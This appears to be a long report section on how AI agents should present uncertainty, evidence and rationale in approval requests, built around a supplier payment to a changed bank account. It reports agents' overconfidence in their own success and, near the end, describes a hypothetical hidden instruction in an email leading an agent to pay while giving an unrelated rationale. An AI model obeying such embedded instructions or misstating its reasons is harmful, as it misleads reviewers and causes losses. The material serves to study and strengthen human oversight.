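Two of these grades would mislead a reviewer who read only the labels. A 5 means "improbable", but every genuine change of bank contradicts the old record until someone updates it. A 4 means "doubtfully true", but the call log gets a 4 only because there is nothing to compare it with, and nobody has any particular reason to doubt it. The best grade, B1, went to the one claim that has no bearing on which account is right, so averaging the grades would make the payment look safer than it is.

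Nobody appears to have tested source grades on people approving an agent's actions. The evidence comes from studies of officers and analysts rating intelligence reports, and of people reading news articles or chatbot answers. Grades might help reviewers notice a weak source, or they might reassure people as the green ticks did in the Magentic-UI study. Before adopting grades, an office should test them on its own reviewers.

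If an agent grades its sources, plain words are safer than codes. The captains in Samet's study were finishing an intelligence course, yet on average they could supply only 64% of the missing words in the scales' definitions. An accounts clerk should not have to learn what F5 means. The request could instead say: "The new account number comes from one email. Nobody has confirmed who sent it. The supplier portal lists a different account, and no independent source supports the change." This wording gives the reviewer the reasons behind the grade, but neither the reasons nor the grade can make up for a source the agent left out (see the section on slanted requests).

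## Stating probability and confidence

Source grades describe separate pieces of evidence, but the reviewer of the supplier payment has to decide whether the new account belongs to the supplier, and several pieces bear on that claim. An agent can report both the probability that such a claim is true and the analytic confidence behind that probability, meaning how sound its basis is. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with an analyst who gives an election candidate a 50% chance of winning. The analyst may have studied the race closely and found it even, or may know nothing about it.

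### The reactor at al-Kibar

In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser take the story from Hayden's memoir. Analysts were virtually certain that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but they had found no plant for reprocessing its fuel and no sign of work on a weapon. Hayden therefore told Bush that he could offer that judgement only "with low confidence". Bush answered that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike.

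Had Hayden given only the probability, Bush would have heard that the reactor was almost certainly military and might have assumed that someone had the proof. Low confidence was not the whole reason for holding back, however. Analysts believed that the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so the United States could keep watching at little cost. (Israel destroyed the site later that year.)

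Classical decision theory gives the soundness of an estimate no direct role, so a 90% chance counts the same whether it is based on extensive evidence or a hunch. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but argue that confidence still matters, partly because people expect real evidence before anyone does harm, and partly because a little more work might change a weak estimate. They divide analytic confidence into three parts because a single label such as "low" can't show which part is lacking.

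**Reliability of available evidence** is how much an estimate depends on facts about the case rather than on prior assumptions. A doctor may tell a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely simply because it is rare. If the doctor gives the same probability after a long series of tests, it has a much better basis.

The **range of reasonable opinion** is how far informed people could differ about the right probability. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team tracking him put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the mistakes over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

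**Responsiveness to new information** is how much the estimate would probably change if someone investigated further with the time and means available. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for other ways of finding out who lived in the compound. By the following spring officials had exhausted these, and each week of waiting raised the risk that the occupants would leave. The evidence was still circumstantial, but more waiting was unlikely to improve it.

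### Whether people can use the distinction

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the three parts on 223 national security professionals at the US National War College. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain building at either 60% or 75%. A sentence then described the evidence as plentiful or scarce, the analysts' disagreement as minimal or significant, and their estimate as likely or unlikely to change with further investigation. The researchers randomly varied the probability and all three descriptions.

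Every item influenced the answers. A higher probability, less disagreement and a more settled estimate each raised support for acting. More reliable evidence seemed to do so as well, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The clearest pattern was in whether people wanted to gather more information first, which they rated from 1 to 7:

| | Estimate could change with more work | Estimate unlikely to change |
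|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants wanted to wait when they might learn something by waiting. Otherwise they were more willing to act, unless the experts disagreed. A sensible reviewer would treat an approval request the same way, and participants did so without training, after reading one sentence. But the scenarios had no right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra information improved their decisions.

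A second experiment suggests that writers can tell the three parts of confidence apart without special training. Its 1,000 participants, recruited online, made political forecasts and rated each one on all three parts. They gave all three the same score only 17% of the time, and the differences between scores varied consistently with the question. For example, they reported plenty of evidence and little chance of changing their minds about whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, but also more room for disagreement than usual.

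### The American standard for probability words

US intelligence agencies follow a directive known as ICD 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives analysts seven steps of probability, with two sets of words for them:

| Term | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
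| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use one set of probability terms within a report. Analysts must also explain what makes a major judgement uncertain, such as old or missing information, and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change the judgement. If they use a confidence level such as "high confidence", they must not put it in the same sentence as a probability term, because readers confuse the two. ODNI reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to its page *IC Analytic Standards*.

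The directive has no matching table for confidence. It lists factors that may affect confidence, including the quantity and quality of the sources, but doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low". In a paper written in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) reported that agencies disagreed about the criteria and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The paper's example of a nonsensical pairing was a low-confidence judgement that one country will "almost certainly" invade another.

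Yet Hayden told Bush something very similar, and the pairing made sense because "low confidence" can mean that the conclusion comes from general reasoning and nobody has found direct evidence. It looks absurd only if the label is taken to mean doubt about the conclusion. Even specialists read the label both ways, so an approval request should leave it out and state what evidence is missing.

The scale also covers only 1% to 99%, and its terms are too coarse for many approvals. "Almost no chance" is the nearest term for both a 0.2% and a 4% chance of fraud, but on a €48,200 payment the average loss is about €96 at 0.2% and €1,928 at 4%.

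### Words, numbers, or both

A table of definitions helps only readers who use it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues asked 924 members of the public to read sentences from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Some saw the official probability range in brackets after the words. Others could open a table through a link, or see the range by moving the mouse over the words, and a control group saw the words alone. Participants then gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer had in mind.

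Wintle and colleagues measured agreement by the overlap between a participant's range and the official one. Suppose someone reads "very unlikely" as 1–15%, when the standard has 5–20%. The two ranges share the 10 points from 5 to 15, and together they cover the 19 points from 1 to 20:

overlap = 10 ÷ 19 = 52.6%

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, object that this measure gives people lower scores for interpreting a term more precisely. A person who reads "likely" as 60–75% scores only 60%, even though that range is entirely inside the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin therefore reanalysed the data using the share of the participant's own range that lies inside the official one. The reader of "very unlikely" then scores 10 ÷ 14, or 71%, and the reader of "likely" scores 100%.

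| Where the range appeared | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin's measure |
|---|---|---|
| In brackets beside the words | 66% | 82% |
| On moving the mouse over the words | 40% | 60% |
| In a linked table | 39% | 60% |
| Nowhere | 32% | 51% |

The scores rise, but brackets still score far higher than the link or the mouse-over text. Those two formats did poorly largely because people ignored them. Only 47% of those with the link clicked it, and 46% of those with the mouse-over text reported using it, although the instructions pointed it out.

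When an agent states a probability as a number, adding a word such as "likely" may be unnecessary. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), Mandel and Irwin gave 1,202 people a forecast about civilians in danger, using NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. On Mandel and Irwin's own measure, readers' interpretations overlapped with the scale's ranges by an average of 40% with words alone, 72% with words and numbers, and 75% with numbers alone. The difference between 72% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

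When people saw only words, their median reading of both "likely" and "unlikely" was about 50%. Many answered fifty-fifty, with 37% within a percentage point of it, compared with 9% of those who saw words and numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers. Some may have taken this answer from the forecast's wording, which concerned the chance that "half of these civilians" would survive or die. But words alone did worse even when the fifty-fifty answers were excluded. Numbers didn't guarantee understanding either, since about three in ten people gave a best estimate outside the range printed on their screen.

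Phrases that express the same probability can also lead readers to different decisions. Teigen (2022) explains in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that "possible" draws attention to an event happening and "not certain" to its not happening, even when a speaker would attach the same number to both. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. An agent could therefore change a reviewer's answer without changing its estimate. Giving both sides, as in "90% genuine, 10% not", reduces this effect.

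Teigen reports that people take numbers as a sign of expertise and calculation, and that a narrow range can suggest that the speaker knows more. "87%" is therefore a poor way to report a guess. The evidence should determine the width of a range, and if there is no evidence to set it, the request shouldn't contain a number.

On the whole, models use these words in the same sense as people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions into numbers and found that the models ranked them as people do. The largest difference was over "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People also disagree with each other about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%, so an agent should avoid it. The test covered isolated words, so it can't show whether an agent that writes "likely"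 about a bank account has good reason to.

### What calibration means

Papers on AI mostly use "confidence" to mean the probability a model assigns to being right, which is different from analytic confidence. A model's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. Samet set the same condition for probabilities from human raters.

Take an invented agent with 100 finished tasks:

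| Stated chance of success | Tasks | Successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 39 (65%) | 25 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps in proportion to the number of tasks:

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17

Calibrated estimates can still be useless for telling good work from bad. This agent succeeded on 61 tasks in all, so if it had answered "61%" every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its estimates would not have distinguished successes from failures. Researchers measure how well estimates do this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This agent scores about 0.55.

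### How well agents predict their own success

Real agents have done worse than the invented one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another agent built on the same model then read each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
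|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated good changes from bad ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same bias with GPT-5.1, whose calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across five benchmarks and three methods. Later models may do better, but an office shouldn't assume so without checking the model it uses.

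In one of Kaddour and colleagues' cases, a change was meant to make a library website return an extra book identifier. The reviewing agent saw a small, sensible addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. A second agent, told to look for bugs, noticed that later code would drop the identifier and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. Across all the tasks, telling the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

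For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad changes by about the same amount. Statistically adjusting the original estimates to fit past results corrected them better, reducing the error to 0.01. Such an adjustment makes the estimates match actual success rates overall, but it can't make them better at separating good changes from bad ones. If an agent can hardly tell its successes from its failures, nearly all of its corrected estimates will be close to its average success rate. With Gemini and Claude, the search for bugs lowered the estimates more for the changes that failed, which is a real improvement if it holds up, but the samples were too small to be sure.

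Results for research agents are more encouraging. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models answered hard questions by searching the web and stated their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals tested, including stated confidence, did better than 0.60. Agents often change their line of search, on average 8.5 times per attempt on one of the benchmarks, so an early estimate often concerns a line that the agent later drops. If an approval request includes an estimate, the agent should make it after finishing its checks, just before the action.

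The gap between 0.85 and the scores for programming probably has several causes. One may be how much evidence the agents had that their answers were right. A research agent that finds a person who fits every clue has good evidence for its answer. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewing agents could read the code but not see the test results, so they were judging how plausible the code looked. An agent that has read an email about a bank account, but can't find out who sent it, must also judge mostly by how plausible the email looks.

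*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes confidence in one action from the probability that the whole task reaches its goal. If a task has twenty steps, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. In practice, agents repair some mistakes and repeat others, so this figure is only a rough guide. An agent that asks someone to approve a payment and reports "97% confident" should state whether the figure applies to reading the invoice correctly or to the payment being right.

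Training can help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating probabilities that matched the final outcome of its attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation. The rule for the reward was

reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average an agent earns most under this rule by stating its true chance of success, so it gains nothing by boasting or by false modesty. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But the agent mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An accounts agent trained in this way might learn that changed bank details often mean trouble without being able to recognise the fraudulent email.

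Agents also seem poor at judging how far reasonable conclusions could differ. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read a data analysis and predicted how many of 100 slightly different analyses would reach a more positive conclusion. Its predictions correlated only moderately with the results of repeated runs (0.34), and less so when the data contained no real effect (0.18). Repeating the analysis and reporting the spread of conclusions is more informative than asking an agent to guess the spread.

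Asking several models is a weaker way to gauge the range of reasonable opinion than it seems. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before work began, whether a task would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Agreement among models that are all overly optimistic is not evidence that the range of reasonable opinion is narrow.

### How people read an agent's confidence

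Even a well-calibrated number can mislead readers who don't know what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about a chatbot that displayed its confidence. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source, and several changed their reading during the interview. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". An approver who made the same assumption would skip the check that the approval request was meant to prompt.

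In one study, 5,151 people saw chatbot answers with different labels, percentages, source notes or nothing extra. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, but the effect vanished once people learned whether the answer was correct. Adding "85% confident" to an approval request is therefore unlikely to change a reviewer's judgement much.

In experiments by Steyvers and others, summarised by Petridis and colleagues, people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A reviewer may therefore trust an agent more if it explains its uncertainty in three paragraphs than if it does so in one plain sentence.

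More detailed marking of uncertainty isn't reliably safer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several levels of detail in a large experiment. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relations between parts of the answer led them to open fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. A single mark for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. For a reviewer, one estimate attached to the claim that decides the matter is probably enough. (Studies summarised in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) suggest that showing confidence scores adjusts trust without improving decisions, a problem for the next section.)

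### A form for the request

An approval request can state uncertainty in three short parts: a number or range for one precisely worded claim, the evidence for it and how reliable that evidence is, and the further check that would change the estimate. If two records or two qualified people disagree, the request should give both views, because an average would hide the disagreement.

For the supplier payment, suppose that the company has a record of 40 earlier emails announcing new bank details, and that 36 proved genuine. The request could read:

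> There is about a 90% chance that the new account belongs to the supplier and about a 10% chance that it does not, based on 36 of the last 40 emailed changes being genuine. With only 40 past cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 77% to 96%. Nobody has confirmed who sent this email. A call to the supplier on the number already on file would change this estimate, but the log has no record of one.

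The range is a standard 95% interval for 36 successes in 40. It runs from "likely" through "very likely" to "almost certain" on the ICD 203 scale, so no single term covers it. It accounts for the small number of cases but not for the possibility that this email is unlike the others. Thieves may prefer large invoices, and the company may not know how often the portal still listed the old account when a change was genuine. The agent can list these uncertainties under the basis, but it shouldn't adjust the figure by feel to account for them.

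A 10% chance of losing €48,200 is an average loss of €4,820, and a telephone call takes a few minutes. A reviewer who saw only "90% genuine" might well approve the request. As at al-Kibar, the probability is high, the evidence about this particular case is thin, and waiting does little harm. The last line of the request should therefore influence the reviewer more than the first.

Many claims have no such record. For these, the request should read "No basis for a number" and keep the other two parts. If the agent offers its own estimate, software can print the agent's past accuracy beside it, for example "The agent put this at 90%. It was right in 65% of past cases at that level." The past cases need to be similar to the current one, as with any source's record.

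Sometimes nobody can make the check in time. If the supplier's office is closed until Monday and the invoice is due today, the agent should state this in the third part. The reviewer then has to compare the cost of paying late with the risk of paying a thief. On these figures, accepting a late fee of a few hundred euros would be the better choice.

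## Deciding whether to show the agent's explanation and recommendation

After setting out the action, the evidence and the uncertainty, an agent could also argue for approval. The agent's first request for the €48,200 included both a rationale ("The €48,200 is therefore due") and a recommendation ("I recommend approval"). In the most direct test so far, people judged best when they saw evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped them when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. However, they were checking facts rather than approving actions, and evidence alone didn't reliably beat every fuller format.

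### Ten groups of fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. The researchers also built an AI checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, wrote its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran the checker 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the checker's confidence.

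The checker was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average paid rater. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or less, it was correct only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. So the researchers used the checker's answers when its confidence was higher and studied how to help people with the rest.

Ten groups, with an average of 72 people each, judged the doubtful sentences. One group had no help. The others saw different selections from the checker's output, including search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. (One saw arguments for both answers, which the next section covers.) Three of the ten groups show the main pattern:

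| What people saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the published figures. Quotations with search results were the only format that improved judgements when the checker was right without harming them when it was wrong. The three formats that made judgements significantly worse when the checker was wrong all combined an overall verdict with either reasoning or a confidence score, even though people saw a warning that the material could mislead them. Search results without selected quotations hardly helped (68.7%), so the checker was useful for finding relevant passages, even on sentences where its conclusions were unreliable.

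The overall gain from evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. It was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine formats with the unaided group. If no format made any difference, at least one would still produce a result this strong up to about 19% of the time. Evidence alone did significantly better than showing only verdicts and confidence and better than showing opposing arguments, but not significantly better than showing the full argument.

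The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with showing evidence alone, adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points when the checker was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better checker, showing the reasoning and verdicts would make them more accurate once the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. Agents' proposals are usually right more often than that, but approving a bad action tends to do more harm than refusing a good one. If one request in a hundred is bad, evidence alone is the better choice on these figures when a bad approval does more than about 35 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal.

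The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool judged the doubtful sentences correctly 74.1% of the time without help. Showing them evidence no longer made a reliable difference, and showing them the checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. A format that helps new reviewers may hinder experienced ones.

### Evidence with an explanation

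Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, viewed explanations more favourably. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims with help from an AI system that gave the wrong verdict on half of the claims. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its percentage certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group got no explanation, another got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

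| Explanation shown | Used the AI when it was right | Used the AI when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People still found them helpful, and some reported spotting faults in the AI's logic by comparing the explanation with the documents. Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence and explanations work well together. But this conclusion relies on what people said they found useful, since their decisions were no better with an explanation than without one.

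The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared different things. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of removing the verdict and reasoning. Warren and colleagues always showed the verdict and evidence, so they could only test whether adding an explanation did further harm. Their experiment included just four wrong predictions per person, so it could have missed a modest effect.

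The studies also used different measures. Jain and colleagues scored each judgement against the truth, so a rater misled by the checker's verdict lost accuracy. Warren and colleagues let participants choose more research, so a person could avoid a wrong prediction without knowing what was wrong with it. Their study had first asked whether each claim was true, but participants in trial sessions read the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to the AI's output.

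The explanations were also easier to check in the second experiment. They referred to particular passages in two documents that were one click away, so a reader could quickly compare the two, and 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. By contrast, people in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely checked the web addresses behind citations. An approval request should therefore show the decisive passage on the screen, with a link to the rest. People given an explanation were also less likely to open all the evidence (last column of the table), so the passage should probably go above any explanation.

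### Research after seeing the AI's answer

Evidence may help people less once they have a conclusion in mind. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and supporting argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look into, written by the same model.

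The list did not help. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it were right 74% of the time. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues want future studies to use this baseline, because a method for helping human judges should at least beat always agreeing with the AI.

The study also recorded how sure people were before and after their research. Confidence in the AI's answer rose even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Some participants said they had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". They treated the lack of a contradiction as support, although they might not have recognised one in an unfamiliar field. For questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

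*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that searching worked better with everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. The 560 participants rated the accuracy of true and false AI answers. Some saw three Google results beside each answer, some ran their own search, and some had neither. Seeing results and searching both lowered the ratings of false answers, and people who ran their own search also rated true answers higher.

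The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the difference. A search about chewing gum quickly turns up a page that contradicts a false answer, while a search about hearsay turns up rules and exceptions that a layperson can use to support either answer. In the payment case, the supplier portal contains the evidence against the payment, as the page about gum does against the false answer. A reviewer who looked only at the invoice and the order would find no such evidence and might become more confident in the payment.

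### Why explanations had seemed to work

Before 2021, many experiments reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

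Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short written argument.

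On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights explaining that answer were right 88% of the time. The explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. In the beer and law tasks, people did better with an explanation when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

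Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone correctly judged the reviews that the AI got wrong, so those who saw its explanations may have recognised its mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to choose the right one of four possible exits from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, left, up".

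The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no reliable difference in small and medium ones. The written route did no better than showing no explanation.

A simple comparison accounts for this pattern. Checking is worth the effort when

cost of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × share of errors the check would catch × loss from an error

As an invented example, suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, a wrong answer costs the participant €1, and the participant would pay 10 cents to avoid a minute of effort. A check that catches every error saves 20 cents on average.

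| Maze and explanation | Time to check | Cost of checking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 20 seconds | 3 cents | Check |
| Small, highlighted route | 10 seconds | 2 cents | Check |
| Large, none | 5 minutes | 50 cents | Accept unchecked |
| Large, written route | 4 minutes | 40 cents | Accept unchecked |
| Large, highlighted route | 30 seconds | 5 cents | Check |

The explanation changes the decision only if it lowers the cost below 20 cents. This would also explain some earlier failures. Checking an argument about a law test question takes about as much thought as answering the question, so the argument saves the reader little effort.

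The comparison also includes the share of errors that a check would catch, which was unusually high in the mazes. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. For the law test, Bansal and colleagues wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so those explanations contained no sign of a mistake as obvious as a crossed wall.

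The same difference may explain why money helped in one experiment and not in another, since extra effort helps only if the explanation gives a careful reader a way to find the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one. Jain and colleagues offered double pay to raters who were at least 80% accurate, but people who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

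An office reviewer may have far less to lose from a bad approval than their employer does. Suppose a reviewer believes that one payment in 1,000 is wrong, values their time at €30 an hour, and would suffer €500 worth of trouble for approving a bad one. A perfect check is then worth 50 cents to the reviewer, or one minute of their time. To the company, which could lose €48,200, the same check is worth €48.20, or about 96 minutes. The reviewer might therefore compare two account numbers printed side by side but skip a five-minute telephone call, which is another reason to make the call compulsory.

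### What the meta-analyses compared

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

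They made two main comparisons:

- Against people alone, people with AI did better (*g* = 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.74).
- Against people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better in that experiment, people with AI did worse (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

AI advice usually improved people's performance, but on average, using only the person or only the AI, whichever performed better, would have improved it more. Vaccaro and colleagues examined explanations separately, by comparing experiments that showed an explanation with those that didn't. They found no significant difference in results, and none for showing the AI's confidence either. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

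Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying bird species. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

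An update from October 2026 covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results, and checked only small samples themselves. Overall, people and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people working alone, a finding the researchers treat as exploratory. It is also what we would expect from Bansal and colleagues' argument if explanations lead people to agree more often with an AI that is better than they are.

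Neither meta-analysis can show whether an office should have reviewers. With approvals, "AI alone" means carrying out every action without review. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are bad, and a reviewer stops six of them but also refuses 20 harmless ones. The reviewer makes 24 mistakes, while approving everything makes ten, so reviewing looks worse on accuracy. But the reviewer also prevents six bad actions, which may matter far more than delaying 20 harmless ones.

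### Explanations that do not describe the cause

Even a persuasive, accurate rationale may not describe why the agent proposed the action. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the output. A language model writes its rationale the same way it writes any other text, which doesn't guarantee that the rationale describes the computation that led it to propose the action.

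Suppose the email about the new bank account also contained a hidden instruction for the agent to treat the account as verified. The agent prepares the payment because of that instruction, then writes that the invoice matches the order. A reviewer who checks this statement will find that it is true, but it had nothing to do with the agent's choice of account.

In several of the experiments above, the explanation was only loosely connected to the verdict. Bansal and colleagues took the law test arguments from a preparation book or wrote them themselves, while a separate model chose the answers. Warren and colleagues had a model explain its verdicts and then edited some of the explanations for consistency. Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict across runs but showed raters the reasoning from one run that agreed with it. Another model, trained on human preferences between outputs, picked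 that run. When the majority was wrong, raters therefore saw the argument for the wrong verdict that this model predicted people would like best, which may help explain why the reasoning misled them so badly.

These experiments show how people respond to an AI's argument, but they can't show how well people would use a reliable explanation of what caused its answer. Such an explanation could help reviewers catch mistakes. If an agent reported that it chose a bank account because an email told it to, the reviewer would immediately see that this was a poor reason to pay.

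Without that assurance, a reviewer should treat the rationale as claims to check, not as a report of the agent's motives. The reviewer can check whether the account belongs to the supplier without knowing why the agent chose it. The supplier portal shows the old account number even if the rationale is unfaithful, so that evidence is still useful. Someone investigating the agent's motives should start from the trusted record of what it read and did before the payment.

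### From checking facts to approving actions

An approval request can't hide what the agent wants to do. Jain and colleagues could show people evidence without revealing the checker's verdict, but a request to pay €48,200 to a new account already reveals which answer the agent favours. Leaving out the rationale and recommendation may therefore help less than it did in their experiment. (Asking reviewers for their own view before they see the proposal might help more, and the next section discusses it.)

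The evidence may also be less trustworthy than in Jain and colleagues' study, where the quotations came from web pages and software confirmed that they were word for word. In the payment case, the most important document is an email that a thief may have written to persuade the reader. If so, presenting the email as evidence without comment would give the reviewer the thief's argument in place of the agent's. The request should show the email beside the conflicting entry in the portal.

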